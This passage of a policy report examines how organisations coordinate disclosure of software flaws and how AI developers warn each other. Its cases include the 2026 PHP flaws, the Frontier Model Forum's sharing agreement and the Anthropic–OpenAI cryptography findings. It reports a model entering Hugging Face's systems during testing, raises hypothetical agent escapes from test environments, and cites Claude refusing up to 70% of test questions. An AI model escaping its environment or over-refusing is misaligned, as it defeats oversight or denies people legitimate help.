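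The early release came while most distributors were still being notified. A Red Hat engineer had started offering details to the makers of other free operating systems that morning. SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux heard about the flaw a few hours before the public did. Ubuntu and Gentoo had asked for the details but were still waiting when the news came out. Debian's security team, most of it in western Europe, spent the evening building updates and trying to work out how serious the flaw was.

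If two AI developers discovered the same danger within days of each other, each might keep it quiet for fear of tipping off the other. A coordinator that received reports from both could tell them the secret was less valuable than they thought.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the PHP case, AI models helped find the flaws and an AI developer helped organize the response. When a web request exceeded PHP's memory limit, PHP stopped partway through whatever it was doing. If it stopped at the wrong moment, it left half-built data that it later treated as valid. An attacker could choose that moment with a carefully crafted upload and then run code on the server without logging in. A second, related flaw left PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request.

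The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer had noticed the memory problem two years earlier, in 2024, but nobody knew of a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions. Rival AI developers would find consensus even harder to reach, because a firm that stood to lose from a decision could withhold its agreement.

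On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, a program in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its security models. Calif reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) says that the repair eventually changed 390 files because the faulty assumption appeared throughout the language.

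Besides fixing PHP, the project had to give distributors time to prepare, because it publishes source code and most people get PHP through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or ready-made software images. The PHP team also gave Cloudflare and other firewall companies enough information to block attacks on sites that would be slow to update. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), based on an interview with a member of the response, reports that the team had no direct contacts at some of the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached them on its behalf. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the company led the coalition, but credits PHP's maintainers with leading the fixes and the release. OpenAI was also promoting a program and a model, but the PHP side's account of the introductions supports the claim that the company was useful.

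The release was planned for Thursday, October 22. On Tuesday the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online. An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and another security company, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team moved the release up to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. It could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

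At 07:41 that Wednesday Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, published its own fixed builds. Anyone who downloaded them had more than six hours to work out the flaw from the fix. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, gives both sides. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates attackers' first attempts to October 17.

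Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because someone is always probing and an embargo that ended at the first attempt would never last. Barnes seems right on the evidence made public so far. But the disagreement arose because the participants hadn't agreed on what event would end the embargo, and nobody was responsible for declaring that it had happened. AI developers would have the same problem with the conditions for ending a pause, with more money at stake.

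For future embargoes, the more important part of Lorenc's account is how little Chainguard needed to know to find the flaw. On October 16, 2026, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc said Chainguard found the flaw that night by giving a frontier AI model a basic prompt. The name of the software was apparently enough, whereas Brainsmoke had needed a detailed news article to reproduce the processor attack in 2018.

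Many site owners took their sites offline on Wednesday. Finland's government shut down its public web services, the Dutch cyber security agency closed its website, and the Wikimedia Foundation took some systems down as a precaution, according to Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026). Several BBC program pages went offline too, although the BBC had not confirmed that PHP was the reason. Meanwhile, poor advice had spread along with the rumors. Daubois found that the most commonly recommended setting protected only against the second flaw, and that none of the write-ups he read mentioned the best temporary defense against the first. A group that keeps a secret should probably have accurate public instructions ready from the first day, in case it has to publish them early.

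The damage was smaller than many had feared. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that site owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking by October 30. The longer-term problem is that many of them will never update. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of vulnerable systems may not receive a patch. Compared with that, six hours of early access looks like a small part of the risk.

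### Standing arrangements

Security teams can turn to coordinators that already exist when an emergency begins. CERT/CC, the coordinator that heard about Meltdown from the news, dates from 1988, when a worm disabled much of the early internet and the people trying to stop it had no common point of contact. It normally discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the companies have a patch. It also runs an online platform where whoever found the flaw and the affected companies can discuss it together. Intel's separate agreements had prevented the Linux companies from having this kind of shared discussion in 2017.

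The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association founded in 1990, publishes voluntary guidelines for cases that involve many parties. FIRST advises participants to work out early who else is affected, keep everyone informed of changes to the disclosure date, and prepare for a leak. The guidelines allow two companies that have never met to start with the same expectations.

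FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who else may see a message. Red limits the message to the people who received it. Amber allows them to share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version excludes the clients. Green allows them to share it within their wider professional community, and clear sets no limit. A recipient who wants to share it more widely has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force of their own, but an engineer can apply one in seconds, without waiting for lawyers.

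The linux-distros mailing list is stricter. Finders use this private, encrypted list to warn the makers of Linux distributions about flaws, and its rules allow no flaw to stay secret for more than 14 days. A finder who needs longer has to wait before telling the list, so distributors mostly hear about a flaw when a patch is nearly ready. This keeps the most dangerous period short, but the limit makes the list unsuitable for a problem like Meltdown, where distributors had to help design the repair.

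Some developers doubt that even two weeks is realistic now. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, predicted the end of embargoes and began publishing fixes immediately, leaving out of their descriptions the details that would reveal a vulnerability. Replying from Debian in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Perez (2026) objected that this also hides which changes matter for security, which distributors need to know to decide what to send their users urgently. Both have a point. A quiet fix works only if attackers don't notice it among thousands of other changes, and AI models are good at reading thousands of changes.

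Banks have a more permanent arrangement. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), founded in 1999, is a nonprofit funded by its member firms. Members report attacks and suspicious activity, anonymously if they prefer, and the center's analysts pass the information on with Traffic Light labels. When attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic in September 2012, FS-ISAC raised its threat level for the whole industry. Banks compete for customers, but they expect the same people to attack them, and a bank that gives a warning this month may need one next month. Of these arrangements, FS-ISAC is the closest to a standing promise to warn. Its members also deal with each other every week, so they already have a working relationship when a crisis begins.

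### One report, from finder to public notice

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free image-reading library that Linux distributions, browser makers and phone companies all build into their products.

On day 1 the researcher writes privately to the library's maintainer and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days. Chainguard's *Terms and policies*, for example, set that limit for flaws the company finds in other people's software, with up to 14 more days if a fix is about to appear. At this stage confidentiality depends on two people. If the maintainer does nothing, the researcher can punish them by publishing the flaw. The maintainer has little leverage over the researcher beyond the public credit that most finders want.

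According to The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the maintainer should acknowledge the report within a few days, even before judging it. By day 10 the maintainer has reproduced the flaw and realized that phone companies also use the library, but doesn't know whom to contact there. The researcher brings in CERT/CC, which opens a case and invites the companies' security teams. Each invitation means more people know about the flaw. A company that leaks it can expect later notice of the next flaw, or none. This penalty deters leaks because security teams receive many such reports, and a company without early notice has to defend its customers after attackers have read the same public announcement.

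By day 35 the patch works. The maintainer sends it to linux-distros and proposes to publish on day 42, well within the list's limit. Members can now build and test their updates but cannot release them. They may tell only the colleagues needed for the work. The list's operators can remove a distribution that breaks the rules, and everyone in the field would notice the removal because the list accepts members by name against published criteria.

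If the flaw leaks on day 39, the embargo no longer serves a purpose, so the list's members publish as soon as they can. Otherwise, the maintainer releases the patch at an agreed hour on day 42, the distributors and phone companies send out their updates, and CERT/CC posts a public notice. The researcher describes the flaw on a public mailing list, and everyone's obligations under the embargo end.

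None of these sanctions involves a court. A contract could allow lawsuits, but a lawsuit over a leak would take years, and the harm would be done on the first day. Exclusion works best on firms that expect to need the next report. By Lorenc's account, Chainguard was working through hundreds of disclosures a day, so losing access would presumably harm it considerably. It released its builds anyway because it believed its users were in immediate danger, and the PHP Foundation publicly criticized it. The threat of exclusion will not deter a firm that thinks the current emergency matters more than all later ones, as an AI developer might during a capability jump.

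### What the cases have in common

Personal trust usually came before coordination. Vixie took Kaminsky seriously after 40 seconds on the phone and could call the right people at other companies. ICANN's review of Conficker called trust critical. The PHP response had to reach companies that its organizers did not know. Participants coordinated for ten weeks, then several acted on their own within a day or so.

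The size of the group only partly explains how long a flaw stays secret. More than 80 vendors knew about the DNS flaw, and they kept it secret for longer than the group of nearly 100 that knew about the PHP flaws. The DNS vendors had a patch that revealed little about the flaw, and nobody in 2008 could turn a rumor into an attack overnight. If AI models have permanently made that possible, embargoes will have to become shorter, and firms will need to do more of the preparation before anyone finds a flaw.

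Each group kept to a narrow technical task, whether changing how servers choose a port, blocking a list of domain names or repairing a particular piece of code. Anyone could see whether the participants had done their part, and engineers from competing firms could discuss the work without touching on prices or product plans. Three of the groups also had a date on which the secrecy would end. The Conficker group had no such date and had to keep blocking domain names for as long as infected machines kept trying to connect to them. An embargo on an AI capability would have the same problem.

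The conveners were less neutral than the textbook arrangement suggests. Microsoft hosted the DNS meeting and had its own products to fix. OpenAI approached cloud hosts about flaws that its own model had helped to find. The important condition seems to have been that the convener gained nothing by leaving others exposed. An AI developer that organized a response to a danger in its rivals' models would have more trouble persuading them that it met this condition, which is an argument for having someone else organize the response.

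Every group also left out people who needed to know or told them too late, often by accident. For example, an engineer did not have the right contact, or the news broke before the next message went out. An up-to-date contact list would prevent many of these failures.

Four famous cases cannot show how often such efforts work. Companies rarely write about a meeting that nobody attended or a warning they decided not to send. The missing cases may also include successes, because a group can handle a flaw so quietly that the public never hears of it. Sophos mentions in passing that vendors had tried something like the DNS release before, over a protocol for managing network equipment, and had never really managed it. That attempt is far less well known than Kaminsky's. Participants also tend to write the histories. ICANN reviewed its own work on Conficker, and the PHP Foundation told the story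 of its own release. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) was an outside study funded by the Department of Homeland Security, but it relied partly on interviews with the working group's members. These cases are better evidence of how a response can work, and where it tends to fail, than of how likely rival AI developers are to manage one.

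## Through which channels can AI developers warn each other now?

AI developers have one standing channel for warning their rivals, which runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers fund. The channel is much younger than the arrangements that software makers and banks use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $3 million for the 2025 financial year. Each company has one seat on the board, and most board members work on policy or public affairs.

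### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on exchanging safety information about their most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had worked with the Forum over the previous year to define what members could share and to set up legal protections.

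The agreement lets members share three kinds of information with each other. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, with details of the likely attackers and their methods. The third is capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to cyberattacks, and to models acting autonomously.

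A sudden capability jump would normally count as a capability of concern, so the agreement already formally allows developers to warn each other about one. However, this is the kind of warning a developer has most reason to withhold.

The Frontier Model Forum also tries to make warning a rival less risky for the sender by limiting how the recipient can use the information. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For instance, a company may use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to test its own model or generate training data to close a known safety gap. It may not use the information simply to build a better product.

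These limits probably work well for jailbreaks, which have few other uses for a developer. They are harder to apply to a capability, because a research team cannot forget that a rival has achieved it, and if the team then reproduced the capability, the breach would look like ordinary progress.

The agreement is voluntary, and it allows members to warn each other without committing them to do so. A developer that finds a danger still loses something by reporting it, though the limits on how the information can be used may reduce that loss.

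### What members have shared

The Forum tried the idea out before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the threats it was seeing, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. By May 2026, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

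Neither account describes any warning from start to finish, or gives the number of warnings or how long they took to arrive. All of this evidence comes from the organization that runs the channel. It shows that information moves between the companies, but not that it would move within a day.

It is also unclear whether any member has warned the others about a new capability. The February update reports that members shared the information the agreement covers, which would include capabilities, but its specific examples are all flaws, collections of jailbreaks or safety practices.

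Members might not agree on what deserves a capability warning. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), argued that the latest models' cyber abilities followed a long trend and were not a sudden jump. Researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% a year later. As Meserole noted, the leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93%. Epoch AI found that the same model was ahead of trend, but it measured only the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Both findings can be right, but a company that preferred to say nothing about such a model could have pointed to the SWE-bench score and concluded that it had nothing unusual to report.

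The text of the agreement is not public. The Forum's published descriptions mention no deadline for sending a warning and no penalty for a member that withholds one, leaks one or uses one for its own products. They also don't specify who receives an urgent message at each company, or whether anyone is on duty at the weekend. The agreement itself may cover some of this.

Keeping the warnings themselves secret makes sense because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the case for keeping the rules for handling them secret is weaker. The linux-distros mailing list publishes its rules and still handles unpatched flaws. Outsiders can tell when a Linux distributor has broken those rules, which gives distributors a reason to follow them. If an AI developer sat on a warning for a month, nobody outside the Forum could tell whether it had broken the rules.

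### Developers outside the Forum

Meserole named the same six members in June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its news, showed no announcement of a new member between May 2024 and September 2026.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most obvious American developer missing from the Forum. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit that names it alongside three of the Forum's members. The Chinese developers are also outside the Forum, including DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run. At the June hearing, Meserole estimated that leading foreign models had once been 12 to 18 months behind American ones and were now perhaps four to six months behind. If that is right, a dangerous capability that appears inside the Forum will probably reach developers outside it within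 six months, whether or not anyone has warned them.

The Frontier Model Forum's conditions for joining help explain who is missing. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a group of careful companies, but they also exclude developers with weak safety reviews, who may most need to hear about a flaw.

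The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and was still working on this in May. Including Chinese companies would be harder. Even for existing channels within industry, Meserole asked the government in the written testimony to clarify what developers may share under export control law as well as antitrust law.

For now, publication is the main way to reach everyone. Google, for example, issues a quarterly report on how attackers use AI. Developers outside the Forum can read such a report, but so can attackers, which makes it a poor way to describe a flaw they can still exploit.

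### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's issue brief separates three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before anything has gone wrong | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
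| Participants | Developers, researchers and governments | Companies, regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

The agreement covers information sharing. It permits a company to use what it learns for incident response, but only to improve its own emergency plans. According to the brief, the affected developer would lead the response to an incident, with help from outside lawyers, technical consultants, security contractors and sometimes government agencies. The brief does not list rival developers as helpers, although a rival whose model had the same flaw could presumably count as an affected party.

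The Forum's joint work on dangerous prompts is the closest thing to a joint fix. It has produced useful shared documents and test data, but a group can prepare those over months. The public descriptions include no commitment for engineers from two companies to work together on an urgent problem the night it appears, and they don't mention a coordinated pause.

Even an urgent warning doesn't quite fit the scheme. The brief describes information sharing as proactive, with participants exchanging lessons "in anticipation of future risks" and not in reaction to a particular event, such as a developer's agents escaping from a test environment. The agreement does let the developer tell the others about an escape, because the escape route is a vulnerability, and a channel that people use every week for routine matters should make this easier, as it does for banks. But the Forum has not described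 a separate procedure for urgent messages.

### The test of adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation recently gave the channel a fairly easy test. In this practice, someone covertly sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers to copy its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, warns that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Members also have a commercial reason to stop the practice, since they paid to develop what others are copying. The culprits are outside the group, and a company that reports them gives away little of its lead.

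Sharing should help because, as Meserole told the subcommittee, the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies. Someone who splits distillation queries among several developers' models may look like an ordinary heavy user to each developer.

On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Two months later, Meserole gave the subcommittee a much more cautious account. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), he testified that because of antitrust law the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that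 its members had not discussed how to counter it.

The two accounts are broadly compatible. Bloomberg's headline referred to a joint effort to combat copying, but the article described companies exchanging information to detect it. Meserole implied that members did discuss detection, though carefully. The simplest explanation that fits both accounts is that some companies shared limited information about suspicious activity and each then decided alone how to respond. Bloomberg also named only three companies, while Meserole was speaking for a forum of six. Neither account specifies what information the companies shared, so the extent of their cooperation is uncertain.

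Meserole's version deserves more weight on countermeasures because he gave it under oath and in his own name. But he was also asking Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, which gave him some reason to stress the obstacle. In his written testimony, which was milder, he asked for guidance and added in a footnote that clarity about distillation would be "especially valuable", but did not mention that members had avoided the subject.

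A company can do quite a lot without an agreement with a competitor. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that in January Google had taken down IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through home internet connections. More than 500 groups had been using it to hide their locations or carry out distillation. But such an operation relies on what one company can see.

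Whether or not antitrust law requires it, this caution meant that 15 months after signing an agreement with legal protections built in, the members still had not discussed how to stop a practice that harmed several of them. The engineers working on Meltdown and Spectre had the same trouble before their lawyers agreed on terms. In a capability jump, the urgent subject could easily be one that no developer's lawyers have considered.

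The distillation episode may make it seem harder for companies to warn each other than it is. Countering distillation together might require companies to agree on which customers to refuse, which is riskier for competitors than telling each other about a jailbreak. The episode is therefore a better guide to joint action than to simple warnings, which the Forum reports its members do exchange.

### When two rivals test each other's models

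Two companies can also deal with each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests included simulated attempts at misuse, jailbreaks, and questions testing whether a model would invent an answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found problems in the other's products, The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed little resistance when Anthropic's testers asked for help planning terrorist attacks, designing biological weapons or making drugs. The Claude models were more vulnerable than OpenAI's to certain jailbreaks. In one set of tests, they also declined to answer in up to 70% of cases, which helped them avoid false statements but made them much less useful.

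Anthropic also concluded that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than its own models. A company has no commercial reason to invent such a finding, so the exercise looks like more than mutual publicity. Both companies cautioned that these were artificial stress tests and might not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic added that its setup may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, particularly in tasks that used external tools.

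A rival that can run such tests can check a competitor's capability warning for itself. But in 2025, both companies were testing models that customers could already use. A warning about a capability jump may well concern an unreleased model, and giving a competitor access to it would reveal far more than a written description would. A neutral tester could perhaps confirm the danger without passing on the details.

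The two companies also faced no emergency, so they had time to choose the tests and write up the results. The exercise is good evidence that competitors can examine each other's safety and publish unflattering findings, but we can learn little from it about how fast they could do so.

Direct arrangements also multiply quickly as more companies join. Six companies would need 15 agreements (6 × 5 / 2) to connect every pair, and seven would need 21. Each pair would have to settle its own terms on confidentiality and access. A shared agreement such as the Forum's avoids that work, although two companies that already trust each other can probably go further with a direct one.

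### Reports to governments

The law requires developers to give some warnings, but to governments, not to each other. California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), both states set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations of total training computation.

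Neither law requires the developer to send its report to competitors. Suppose a company discovers on a Monday that its agents have escaped through a hole in a widely used test environment, and that the escape counts as a reportable incident. Its report is due in New York that Thursday and in California 15 days after the discovery. Meanwhile, its competitors may be running agents in the same environment. The Forum's agreement would let the company warn other members that Monday but would not require it to, and a developer outside the Forum might hear nothing until the news became public.

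The Frontier Model Forum keeps information-sharing between developers separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. In slides presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, it stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that companies will share less if a message to a competitor can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This concern is fair, but it also suits companies that want fewer compulsory reports. A drawback of the separation is that a regulator can learn of a danger that several developers share while most of those developers remain unaware of it.

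The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. A company can send a rival a first warning before it knows the cause. A message such as "Our agents got out this way, check yours" would be useful within an hour, long before anyone could write a reliable account for a regulator.

Developers also have voluntary channels to the federal government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to some of these models. An official who received similar reports from two companies could notice that they had the same problem, as a coordinator might have done with Heartbleed. To help other developers, the official would also need permission to tell them and would have to do so quickly. The Forum's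 brief makes the related point that regulators may be able to receive a report without being able to act on it.

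## What did AI developers do in the capability jumps of 2026?

Developers had several occasions to use these channels in 2026. They mostly warned governments, customers and the public, and only some of what they did required them to talk to each other.

### Restricted releases, from Mythos Preview to Astra

Anthropic made the first decision of the year by itself. In April, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave chosen partners access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. This access also served as their warning, since they could use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own code.

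A Glasswing partner that also trained its own models would have learned mainly about security flaws in its software. Its safety team would have needed different information, such as how the capability appeared and which safeguards worked.

OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government also imposed export controls, which lasted 18 days, and introduced a voluntary 30-day review. OpenAI's rival had held back a powerful model earlier that year on its own judgment. These separate reasons are enough to explain why both companies held back, although an outsider might suspect an agreement.

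A government review can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. If every developer waits 30 days, none gains on the others, and they don't have to reach an agreement among themselves. A voluntary review has this effect only if all the leading developers take part.

On September 1 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic had done something similar in April, and OpenAI could have copied the approach from press coverage. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to reassure investors and governments at the same time. Each therefore had its own commercial reason to look careful.

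### The Hugging Face incident

In July, an OpenAI model entered Hugging Face's systems during testing. On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the incident and admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company.

It is not clear from public information when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, or whether it privately warned other developers before news outlets reported the incident. Those details would be better evidence about coordination than the date of the review. Anthropic had similar, milder incidents, so an early warning might have been useful to at least one competitor.

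### The August letter

The day after OpenAI's report, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter on cyber defense. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, and called for "collective action" to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water treatment plants. AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the signatories' hope of using this "defenders' window" to make the digital world much more secure.

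OpenAI already knew of an example it could not mention, because the PHP flaws it had reported on August 11 were still secret when it signed. The public therefore got a general warning while a small group worked on a specific danger. This division is reasonable as long as the group finishes in time.

The letter is weak evidence of cooperation between rivals. One person can draft a letter and a hundred companies can sign it without their engineers ever speaking to each other. The signatories also gave up nothing by asking hospitals and water companies to improve their defenses, and some signatories sell the tools for doing so.

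Rival developers made more joint declarations in September. The heads of several backed calls for a slowdown, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), all of which a company can carry out without speaking to a competitor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography

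The December episode came closer to the situation this report covers, because two rivals had found the same kind of danger. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published nearly identical versions of a joint statement on their own websites. In the preceding months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

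Most encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. RSA, the oldest widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different problem and gives the same security with much smaller keys, so modern browsers and phones use it by default. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed, but that record is less reassuring once people use AI models to try.

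Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell which company was first or how far apart they were. Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use, whereas the later findings concerned cryptography that people rely on. This probably explains most of the difference in openness.

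The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods approved by the US standards agency NIST that rest on different mathematics. Governments and companies were already planning this move because a future quantum computer could break the older methods. Like the random ports in the 2008 DNS patch, the move is a general precaution that reveals little about the flaw that made it urgent.

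The move is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish it several years from now, but both brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. If they need until the end of June, the work will take another 207 days, nine fewer than the entire Meltdown and Spectre embargo. Each company is moving its own systems, so they seem to be working in parallel rather than jointly, despite the shared date.

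Changing the encryption will not protect messages that someone has already recorded, either. A message recorded in 2026 will still have its old encryption in 2028, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Publishing the method after the change could therefore still do harm, whereas details of a software flaw lose most of their value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch.

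### Who heard first

The companies told the government about their progress before they told the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that these conversations began in the summer. At least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

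This was partly a warning about capabilities, because the companies reported what their models might soon do as well as what they had found. The information stayed secret for months.

*Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that private briefings preceded a joint appeal on December 2, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organizations to change their encryption. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that evening, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but did not say who gave the briefing.

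People were told in almost the reverse order from 2018, when American officials learned about Meltdown from the news. This time officials knew months ahead, and some of the companies that had to change their systems heard before the public did. Everyone else had to wait for the public announcement, as Joyent and DigitalOcean had in 2018, but this time the announcement left out what was broken.

### A week of mixed messages

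On Monday, November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the new generation of encryption. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to that new encryption immediately. The companies later explained that the two matters were unrelated, but the order of the announcements could easily have confused system administrators.

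The government's messages appeared to conflict. The NSA's advisory, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly announced that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off, though few readers would have worked that out from two separate notices.

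On December 3, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery existed, affected cryptography in current use and posed "no immediate threat". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the United States had briefed the agency, which considered the discovery new and valid. Until then, the public had only statements from the companies and from officials working with them. The agency's confirmation was not fully independent, because it had seen the evidence through an ally, but unlike the companies, it was not selling a model.

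Outsiders tried to work out what the attack was. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reasoned that it must run on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress in quantum hardware. He thought that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that RSA might be safe for now. Prince advised people to assume that both were affected. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the labs had not broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

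The price of Bitcoin, whose signatures rely on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Within hours of the warning, someone moved coins out of four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year.

The harm from these guesses went beyond the market. In the PHP case, Chainguard needed little more than the name of the software to find the flaw. The name of a mathematical problem is a much weaker hint, since people have studied these problems for decades, but a rival laboratory or a foreign government could still use it to decide where to direct its computing power.

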